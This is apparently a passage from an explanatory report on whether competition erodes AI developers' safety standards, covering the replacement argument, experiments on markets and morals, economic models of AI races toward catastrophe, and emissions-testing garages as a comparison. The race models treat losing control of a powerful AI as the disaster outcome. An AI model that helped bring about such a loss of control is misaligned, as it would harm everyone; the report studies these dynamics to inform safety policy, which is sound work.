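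Shared blame has a similar effect. If there is a 5% chance each year that a rival's accident ends everybody's profits, a careful company has less expected profit to protect. The threshold rises from 2.2% to 3.4% in the original case, and from 7.4% to 11.3% with the rival.

However, a company can't secretly win back people who want dangerous help, because it has to let them know that the help is available, and journalists will hear of it too. The cuts that are easiest to hide, such as shorter tests or a smaller safety team, save money but don't bring back customers who were annoyed by refusals. So the 7.4% best fits a partial loosening, such as quietly resetting a filter to let more borderline requests through. If the company drops its safeguards openly, q no longer matters, and the only question is whether a supplier known to be careless earns more than one known to be careful.

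The last row of the table shows that cautious buyers help less than one might expect. They raise the safe company's profit by $30 million, but they raise C by the same amount, because a company that cuts safeguards in secret also keeps these buyers until someone finds out. Cautious buyers help more if they ask for audits before they sign, because an audit raises q.

### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

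A company that cares about harm as well as money has a further reason to follow the rival, because refusing may no longer prevent the harm. This is the replacement argument, and *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) gives examples of its use by firms that sell weapons to dictators, doctors who overprescribe opioids, and farmers who say that a ban on cages would only bring in cheaper and less humane meat from abroad. Dewatripont and Tirole identify three premises behind it: the supplier would like to act ethically but would lose market share by doing so, it cares about the ultimate consequences of its actions, and its buyers benefit from the unethical product.

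All three can hold for an AI developer, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how good a substitute the rival offers. Suppose a careful company turns away 100 would-be attackers, and its model would have raised each one's chance of success by ten percentage points. Supplying them all would have led to ten more successful attacks on average. If all 100 go to a rival whose model is just as good, the refusal prevents none of those attacks. If only 60 bother to switch, and the rival's model raises their chances by six points, there are 3.6 more successful attacks, so the refusal prevents 6.4.

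A rival's product fully replaces the careful company's only if it is as good, costs no more, is as easy to use and is available at once. Quality matters most for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Almost any model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but perhaps only the best can find a new weakness in a well-defended bank. Even an open-weight model costs money to run, and the largest ones need expensive computers. Installing a model and removing its refusals also takes some skill, which discourages casual wrongdoers more than determined ones.

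Delay is probably the most important of these. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, a refusal by the leading companies to offer a dangerous capability may delay access to it for some months, until a free substitute appears. That is long enough to repair many software weaknesses if defenders get the stronger model first. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because defenders may have nothing to repair in the meantime.

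Replacement also requires a rival that can serve more customers. Dewatripont and Tirole show that replacement disappears when companies compete by committing to how much they produce, because a supplier's ethical choice then doesn't change how much its rivals sell. A hosted model comes close to this case when all of its owner's chips are busy, but anyone with suitable hardware can run another copy of a downloadable model.

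The argument can even support keeping safeguards. If a customer who leaves will do more harm with the rival's product, the careful company has an ethical reason to retain that customer by charging less, with the safeguards still in place. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a supplier that is more ethical than its competitors lowers its price for this reason if it can afford to.

Under the marginal-risk argument, a developer asks how much risk its model adds to what is already available from other models, search engines and textbooks, and releases the model if the answer is very little. Some AI companies have built this test into their safety policies. The test is reasonable because a model that only repeats a textbook gives an attacker nothing new. But the result depends on what the developer counts as available. A capability may already exist in an obscure model that only a few specialists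 know how to run, and a popular application might still put it within everyone's reach.

The baseline also rises with each more dangerous release. Suppose each company allows itself to release a model 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. After ten releases, the most dangerous model is 63% more dangerous than at the start, though no company has exceeded its limit. Comparing new models with those available on a fixed date would show the total increase, but a company still couldn't tell from this how much its own restraint would have prevented.

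Something similar happens when every seller uses the replacement argument. Two developers might each withhold a dangerous capability if no one else could supply it, yet both release it because each says the other will supply it anyway. Each is right about the other, but only because neither acted on its own preference. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices are fixed, the same market can settle into more than one stable level of ethical behavior, because each supplier has more reason to behave well when the others do. So two developers who trust each other could both hold back. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, suppliers who follow Kant's categorical imperative and choose as if everyone would copy them behave well however strong the competition is.

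Nothing the careful developer does will persuade a rival that truly doesn't care about safety, so the replacement argument can't be dismissed as a self-fulfilling excuse. But the argument is then a factual claim about one rival's product, and outsiders can check it. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to name the substitute and show that it works about as well.

### Does stronger competition make suppliers less ethical?

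A company may keep its safeguards out of conscience even when the benefit to its reputation no longer covers their cost. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can weaken that motive too. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but treat it as a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer. A competitor that hires children, who are cheaper than adults, can lower its prices. Other firms must then lower theirs, so their owners earn less and become less willing to pay for adult workers. Child labor therefore spreads even though nobody has become greedier, and under the strongest competition firms must hire children or close.

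He distinguishes bribes that let a firm off its taxes or import duties from bribes that officials demand for a permit the firm was entitled to anyway. Competition spreads the first kind in particular, because it lowers a firm's costs and rivals have to match them. By the same reasoning, an unrestrained AI rival puts pressure mainly on safeguards that reduce sales or raise costs, and little on reliability or the protection of model weights, which the developer would pay for anyway.

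Shleifer thinks persuasion works better on firms that earn more than they need to survive. Protests can influence Nike, which profits from its brand, and the richest universities can resist some commercial temptations because they have large endowments. An AI developer with a clearly better model is in a similar position but loses it as free models catch up.

Shleifer is more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay for more ethical behaviour, both through government and through private choice. A laboratory experiment gives some support to the point about private choice. When Bartling, Valero and Weber raised consumers' incomes, the share of socially responsible purchases went up. But Shleifer doubts that a firm can wait for public opinion to change. A subcontractor who refuses to hire children, hoping that shoppers will come to prefer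 shoes made by adults, will go bankrupt first. AI developers are in more of a hurry than shoemakers, so a change in public opinion may come too late for them as well.

Dewatripont and Tirole dispute the view that competition generally has this effect. In their model each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethics, and cares about both profit and social harm. Stronger competition pushes in two directions when buyers prefer the less ethical product. Each ethical step loses more customers, since they can leave more easily. But prices and profit margins are also lower, so each lost customer was worth less. Under certain conditions the two effects cancel exactly, and the supplier chooses the level of ethics at which

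moral value of a little more ethics = its extra cost + the price cut that keeps the buyer

with everything counted per unit sold. Nothing in this condition depends on the strength of competition. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 per customer to run and annoys each customer so much that he stays only if the price falls by $1. Keeping it costs the company $2 per customer. If the owners value the harm it prevents at $3 per customer, they will keep it, however easily customers could switch, because the $1 price cut holds on to all of them.

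The result holds only if suppliers weigh consequences in proportion to how much they sell, prices can move freely, and the cost of ethical conduct grows in proportion to sales. When a regulator or a platform fixes the price, suppliers can't offer buyers a discount for accepting a more ethical product. More competition then lowers ethical standards if buyers like the unethical product, and raises them if buyers dislike it.

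Prices also can't move freely if the company would have to sell at a loss. In the example above, the safeguard cuts the margin per customer from $5 to $3. If a rival has already driven the margin down to $1.50, the safeguard turns it into a loss of 50 cents. The owners may still think the safeguard worthwhile, but the company can't keep losing money unless somebody covers the loss. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition becomes very intense and buyers prefer the unethical product, all suppliers end up close to the standard of the least ethical one. A single profit-seeking firm that enters a market of not-for-profits can pull their standard down from the best level for society to its own. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the supplier ethical bottom, and this result fits the unrestrained AI rival better than their main one does.

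How close AI developers are to that point depends on their investors. Investors covered Anthropic's cash shortfall in 2025, so an AI company can keep an expensive safeguard for some time without breaking even, though its investors presumably expect the money back. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that the ethics of investors and workers still matter under intense competition, because people who accept lower returns or wages from a responsible firm lower its costs. This supports Dario Amodei's emphasis on recruits more than the emphasis on customers.

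The condition about costs is doubtful for AI too. The cost of filtering requests grows with their number, but a round of tests before release costs the same whether a model has one million customers or ten million. If a rival takes half of a developer's customers, the cost of the tests per remaining customer doubles. A company that objects to an act regardless of its scale would respond in the opposite way, because it has less revenue to lose by refusing once the rival has taken some of its customers.

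Other economists challenge the irrelevance result more directly. Ponthière and Stevens, in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argue that markets transmit moral values imperfectly and that competition replaces highly ethical suppliers with less ethical ones. Baland and Ferroni accept the model except for its assumption that buyers can see what each company does. In their version, buyers see only the average conduct across companies, and competition weakens the reward from ethical customers but doesn't change the effect of each company's own ethics. Both objections matter for AI, where buyers know little about a developer's precautions.

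Rather than have governments weaken competition, Dewatripont and Tirole would change how firms are run, for instance through a benefit corporation, a legal form much like Anthropic's. But this form only permits managers to give up profit, and the two economists' analysis of not-for-profits implies that it won't be enough when a much less ethical rival leaves no profit to give up.

### What experiments found

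In the best-known experiment on markets and morals, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered people money in exchange for the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, with each seller in charge of a mouse. If the buyer and seller agreed, the mouse died, and if they didn't, neither got any money. Among these sellers, 72% accepted €10 or less, as did 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

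Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral standards. But the people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Participants in Zurich could divide 20 Swiss francs with another person, or leave the money so that the experimenters would donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some participants bargained over the division, and others decided alone which divisions they would accept. In each group some did this once and some ten times. The share willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less was

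| | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues nearly reproduce Falk and Szech's result when they compare, as that study did, one decision made alone with ten rounds in the market. When they compare the same number of rounds in both settings, the market makes almost no difference, and the gap after ten rounds is small enough to be chance. They conclude that repetition, rather than the market, lowered participants' standards, but add that this doesn't prove markets harmless in general.

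The effect of repetition is less simple than the table suggests, because the ten-round figures count each person's least moral choice. The average level hardly changed from round to round. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 never changed the amount they wanted. Among the other 57, 89.5% were willing to take 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1% were willing to in every round. So nearly half of the 57 would accept 10 francs or less in some rounds but wanted more in others.

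An AI developer's least cautious release decision may matter more than its average one. Companies make these decisions repeatedly, often within a few months. A company that loosens a filter on its own servers can tighten it later, but it can't recall a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, however careful its other releases are.

Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) tested whether buyers and sellers still avoid harming a third party when competition increases. Sellers in their laboratory market set a price and chose between a cheap product that harmed outsiders and a costlier one that didn't. If the replacement argument is right, the cheap product should win. Dewatripont and Tirole report that more competition did not reduce participants' concern for outsiders, which fits their own theory. This is encouraging for the business case, but the buyers could see what they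 were buying, and the harmful product's only attraction was its price, whereas someone who wants help with an attack chooses the unrestrained model because of the harm it can do.

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) came closer to testing the replacement argument, in an experiment that Dewatripont and Tirole describe. In one version, a single person chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. In another, eight people each made that choice, and the mouse survived only if all eight gave up the money. Many more people took the money in the group of eight, where giving it up would probably have achieved nothing. People therefore seem to care about results as well as about avoiding personal involvement in harm. A careful developer with an unrestrained rival has even less chance of preventing harm by holding back than these participants did, because it knows that at least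 one other developer has already gone ahead. Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2023), whom Dewatripont and Tirole also mention, found that people use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway less when there is a strong social norm against the act.

The participants in these studies had only a few euros or francs at stake. They had no company to keep in business and no brand, safety team or regulator to consider, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many AI companies would drop their safeguards. The result on replacement probably applies best to AI companies, because executives also want to know whether a sacrifice will achieve anything, and they would lose much more money by making it.

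The mouse markets also give too hopeful a picture of the AI market, because each seller had only one mouse and could save it by refusing to trade, whatever the others did. An AI supplier can serve any number of customers, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Even if nine developers in ten refuse to supply a dangerous capability, the tenth can supply everyone who wants it. The refusals then help only to the extent that the tenth developer's model is worse, more expensive, harder to use or available later.

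## Do economic models of an AI race predict that safety collapses?

AI developers compete for customers, but they may also be racing to reach some decisive capability first. A company that loses sales by spending more on safety can win them back later, but if safety work delays it by a month in a race, it may lose nearly everything. Safety work therefore puts a company at a disadvantage in a race even when customers like the result. Reputation is also a weaker incentive for safety, because most of the company's future depends on winning the race and there are few later sales to protect.

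In most race models, the disaster is something like losing control of a powerful AI, which ruins the racers along with everyone else. This gives even a company that cares only about profit some reason to be careful. But when a company sells help with cyberattacks, the harm can fall on other people instead.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster.

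Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, so a little more safety is worth 1/n per unit, because it makes that many more wins safe. But it also slows the team down, which lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and losing a win costs the team e × s. The teams settle where the two effects balance:

s = μ / (n × e)

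Teams choose full safety if the formula gives a value above 1. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so a bit of extra safety rarely decides who wins.

Teams that know more choose differently. A team that knows only its own capability picks s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e), again up to a limit of 1. If all the capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team. With any more, the second team could cut its own safety and overtake. For μ = 3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

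| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's capability | 30% | 54% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its win unsafe. Information also adds danger, because close rivals can learn that they are close. Two teams here would both choose full safety if uninformed, but almost none if they learned they were equally capable. Neither effect holds in every case. For example, when there is very little enmity and each team knows only its own capability, a third team can make the race slightly safer, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the better of two and can take more precautions.

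If one of two uninformed teams always chooses zero safety, the other still chooses full safety when μ is 3, because it values a win only if it is safe. But the careful team then wins only 22% of the time instead of half, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 78%. When μ is 1.5, safety has more effect on who wins, and the careful team cuts its safety from 0.75 to 0.5. In both cases, most of the danger comes from the reckless team winning rather than from the careful team's response.

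In this example, the reckless team is as likely as the other to be the more capable one. An open-weight developer most of a year behind the leaders would rarely finish first, so its recklessness would matter less in this model than the reckless team's does in the example.

### More companies and faster research

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to a model of this kind of race. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper finds that when an industry splits into more companies, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

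A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Equal companies each divide their resources between speed and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance that its win is safe equals the fraction of its resources that it spends on safety. A company with no rivals spends next to nothing on speed. With two companies, each spends a third of its resources on speed. With five, each spends 44%, and the figure approaches half as the number of companies grows. Dividing the industry among more companies doesn't change its total resources, but it leaves each company with more of the prize to take from others.

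If one of the two companies puts everything into speed, the other raises the share it spends on speed from 33% to 41%. It keeps most of its safety budget because an unsafe win is worthless to it, but it wins only 29% of the time.

Gan's own model follows three AI labs through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slower research is safer because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before each new level of capability.

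A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative risk of catastrophe by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ is how much arriving earlier raises a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three labs, the threshold would be just r, because no lab could gain on another and the labs together would bear the whole risk. A lab deciding alone therefore requires 33 times as much from a month of delay as labs bound by one rule would.

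In Gan's model, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan chose κ to make racing labs put in 50%, so the model doesn't predict that figure. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain.

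When one lab alone slows to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule achieves when it applies to all three labs. Gan's figures also imply that if two labs kept to the slow pace and the third put 95% of its computing power into capability research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 45%, compared with 6% if all three held back and 81% if all three put in 95%. So one unrestrained lab would undo more than half of the benefit of restraint even if the others did not copy it, and they would be tempted to, because each gains by speeding up.

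Safety research can't collapse in this model, because Gan fixes it at 5% of computing power. The labs give up time instead. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for every lab, they put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A lab can therefore devote five times as much computing power to safety research and still race faster than before. Gan applies this result to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits and sets no limit on speed.

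In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. One company releasing its weights falls far short of this, because its competitors still keep their findings secret. But free copies might shrink the prize for finishing first. When Gan lowers the prize's share of the industry's value from 50% to 25%, the labs cut their research from 50% to about 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. It is unknown whether open-weight models shrink the prize by anything close to that much.

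### Releasing a model too early

A company can also rush by releasing a finished model before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study that decision with two companies and two periods. Each company has a model that may be unsafe, and can either release it in the first period or spend that period testing it. Releasing an unsafe model causes an immediate accident, and the company pays for part of the damage. A company that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later.

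Take the case in which testing would reveal any problem. Releasing early, compared with waiting, then changes a company's expected profit by

E + δ × p × (k − ½) if the rival waits, and

E/2 + δ × p × (k − ½) if the rival also releases early.

E is the expected profit from selling an untested model for one period, which Choi and colleagues assume is negative. p is the chance that both models are safe, k is the early company's later market share, and δ is how much the second period counts relative to the first. The second line uses half of E because the two companies share the first-period market, so each takes half of the profit or loss.

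Suppose there is a 20% chance that both models are unsafe and an 80% chance that both are safe. A safe model earns 1 and an accident costs the company 5, so E is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. With k at 60% and δ at 2, the advantage of being first is worth 0.16. If the rival waits, releasing early lowers the company's profit by 0.04, so it waits too. If the rival releases early, doing the same raises the company's profit by 0.06, so it follows. Two careful companies could therefore both wait and test their models, but a company that always skips the tests makes its rival skip them too. Choi and colleagues attribute such outcomes to the fear of missing out. If k rises to 80%, each company releases early whatever the other does.

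Competition can also delay release when testing is poor. If two companies' AI models are similar, one company's release is the best available test of the other's model. A company may therefore prefer to let its rival take the risk and enter the market once it knows the result, even if the two would earn more in total by both releasing early. A reckless competitor can thus make a careful one more patient. When the risk is high enough, neither company releases early, whether or not they compete.

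The patient company learns from harm that the rival's model does to other people, though, and it can do so only if the harm is visible. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can end the damage by withdrawing an unsafe model. That fits a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw downloaded weights.

### When companies slow down by themselves

Companies in these models choose once, or on a fixed schedule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any moment, from a full stop at 0 to a top speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company's capability stays at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at the rate α as its own capability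 advances, and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's advances.

Pacing in this model means moving forward only as fast as safety knowledge does. Whether it can last depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing is:

| Effective hazard | What selfish companies can keep up |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
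| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The lower limit comes from comparing the danger with what the companies gain when both speed up. Below it, they would prefer to race even if they decided jointly. The upper limit comes from comparing the danger with what one company gains by speeding up when its rival's behaviour is fixed. Between the two limits, both companies would be better off pacing, and each will pace if it expects the other to, but neither wants to slow down alone.

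So this model does not predict that safety must collapse. If the danger is great enough, companies that care only about profit hold back without any law or agreement. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because companies then gain less by racing. But no company in the model pays for that research. It progresses at a fixed speed whatever they do, so the model can't show whether competition would reduce its funding.

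The table also shows that, in the middle range, a company should race if its rival always races. Fudenberg and Koh work out a case with the effective hazard at 0.9, in which the leading company slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. This earns it 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a company that only counts profit would still choose not to slow down.

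Above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down, even against a rival that never will. There is no danger while the leader waits at the level that safety knowledge has reached and the rival is still behind. Once the rival catches up, that safe period ends and the leader can resume racing. An unrestrained rival therefore limits how long a careful leader will hold back, and a larger lead allows a longer pause. If free models are less than a year behind, the leaders have some months in which they could slow down.

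Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company develops models internally before releasing them, so its rival sees every advance late. A company that breaks an understanding to pace can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability makes things worse, because the teams choose their safety once and can use the information only to calculate how little safety they need to win. Companies that can respond to one another can use that information to check that the other side is still holding back.

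### A rival that never stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same two economists, deals most directly with an unrestrained rival. In its model, two companies advance at equal speed until each decides to stop for good. Only advancing is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival were standing still, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and stop too.

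If a company stops and its rival learns of this late, the company falls behind in the meantime, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the news is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it could have seen the other do so. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this becomes possible when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. Faster news makes stopping worthwhile, but it creates a war of attrition, in which each company holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. The wait is short when news is fast, because the company that holds out gains only a slightly larger lead.

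Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about the rival's character. Each company may be rational, or it may be what they call a crazy type, which never stops under any circumstances. In their main example, a company that currently earns profit at a rate of 1 can expect future profits worth

- 10 if both companies stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

A company that is certain its rival will never stop will therefore race. Both companies lose more than 85% of what they could have had, but stopping alone would be worse, because the disaster would happen anyway and the company would earn less before it. This is the replacement argument again, in the case where the competitor completely replaces the careful company.

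Suspicion alone has a weaker effect. Suppose that, in the example, news takes two units of time on average. If a company thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither company would want to change alone). Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may stop at once or may race forever. Above 17%, two rational companies are increasingly unlikely to race forever, and when the chance that the rival is rational is 50%, the probability that they do is at most about 4%. With instant news, a 5% chance that the rival is rational would be enough for a company to consider stopping first, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing.

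Faster news doesn't always help, because it also tempts a company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When the chance of rationality is around 8%, somewhat faster news can eliminate the outcome in which both companies stop at once, and stopping returns only if news is much faster.

A competitor that has publicly rejected restraint has close to zero chance of being rational in this sense, and Fudenberg and Koh predict a complete collapse in that case. But the rivals in this model are equally advanced and equally fast. If a careful leader's unrestrained competitor is well behind, the situation is closer to their other model, in which slowing down can bring a period of safety. Stopping is also permanent in *Racing to Ruin*, so a company can't pause for six weeks to test its AI model and then continue.

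The prediction changes again if danger remains after every company has stopped racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies then respond to how quickly the risk is growing, and that a higher level of risk throughout makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. An unrestrained rival that creates a lasting danger could therefore weaken a careful company's incentive to stop, even if the two never compete for customers.

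### An experiment with a race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The pay for each round, in a currency worth 2 pence a unit, was

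| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

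In the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. A player who switches to Unsafe against a Safe rival will win the race but can expect only about 12 units, because of the setbacks. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, however, a player can expect 5.4 units from always choosing Safe and 6.8 from always choosing Unsafe, so one reckless player can give the other a reason to take the 90% risk too.

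Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, which didn't differ, and added the 10% group after seeing the first results. The gap between the 10% group and the others is no longer statistically significant in an analysis of the later rounds that accounts for nationality and other characteristics. Adjusting for nationality matters because about two thirds of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices.

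The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so in the next round roughly doubled. This fits the fear that carelessness spreads from one company to another, but it doesn't prove that it does, because the experimenters didn't control the rivals' choices and each player's moves depended on everything that had happened in earlier rounds.

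The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was barely statistically significant in one of the two main versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed. The data therefore support the idea that players copy a reckless rival more strongly than the idea that they panic at falling behind, and offer little evidence that raising the risk from 60% to 90% makes people careful.

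The design also meant that only a player who won or drew could suffer a setback. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could therefore choose Safe once, lose the race by half a step, and keep about 17 units with no risk. In reality, a company that narrowly loses a race to dangerous AI may still suffer the consequences.

### What the race models leave out

Customers hardly appear in these studies. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, profit depends on how capable the two companies' technologies are, and nobody pays extra for the safer one. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' objectives, and the experiment had no customers. Yet some business buyers pay for reliable models, and some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell.

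A small change to *Racing to the Precipice* shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction b of what safety costs a team comes back to it, because the same work improves its AI. Uninformed teams then choose

s = μ / (n × e × (1 − b))

With five teams, μ at 3 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 40%. It falls to 20% if teams recover a quarter of the cost of safety (b = 0.25), and to zero if they recover two fifths. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may well recover that much. But a refusal that annoys paying customers costs the company more than the time spent building it, so b is negative. At b = −0.25, the chance of disaster rises to 52%. The models assign all safety work the same net cost, which hides the difference between these two kinds.

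The models also leave out conscience, staff who might resign, and owners who would accept a loss. Adding any of these would make companies more careful than the models predict. The kind of danger matters more, and taking it into account would make companies less careful. The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's table includes only disasters that end the companies' own profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also considered the rest of society's losses. Helping with a cyberattack on somebody else's bank adds very little to the hazard in the table, so it belongs in the top row, where selfish companies can sustain only racing. An unrestrained rival changes little in that row, because a company that considered only its profits would have had no reason to hold back before the rival arrived.

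## In which industries did safety fall when rivals cut corners?

Standards slipped at emissions-testing garages, credit rating agencies, Boeing, Uber and the large social media companies while they were competing hard, even though they had to deal with customers, inspectors or courts, which the race models mostly leave out. Four questions help compare these cases: whether a rival loosened its standards first, whether others followed, how anyone measured the change, and what ended it.

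Economists have measured how emissions tests and credit ratings change with competition, but they haven't settled how much of the change competition causes. For Boeing, Uber and social media, there is only a sequence of events, which can show that competitive pressure came before a decision but not what the company would have decided without it. Something went wrong in all five cases, so they can't show how often competition leads to such failures, and some other industries stayed safe despite careless rivals.

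### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State leaves emissions testing to private garages. The owner of a polluting car mostly wants it to pass, though its exhaust harms whoever breathes the air. Garages can't compete on price because the state fixes the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the years researchers studied. They can still attract customers by being lenient. Satisfied owners come back for repairs and servicing, which cost around $2,200 a year on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

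Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Overall, 93% of cars passed. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, which means that about one in eighty of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising with each additional competitor up to the fifth or sixth.

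Customers gave the garages a reason to behave this way. An owner whose car failed the test was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Garages with many rivals nearby might differ from other garages in ways besides competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at tests where competition shouldn't matter much. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had no detectable effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often than other people.

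Competition between garages raised pass rates mainly for cars whose tests were easier to fake. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the checks that the car's computer runs on itself. Cars from 2000 or earlier could take the test with two of these checks incomplete, but newer cars could have only one incomplete. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The garages' incentives were much the same for both groups, so making the test somewhat harder to fake appears to have removed most of the effect of competition.

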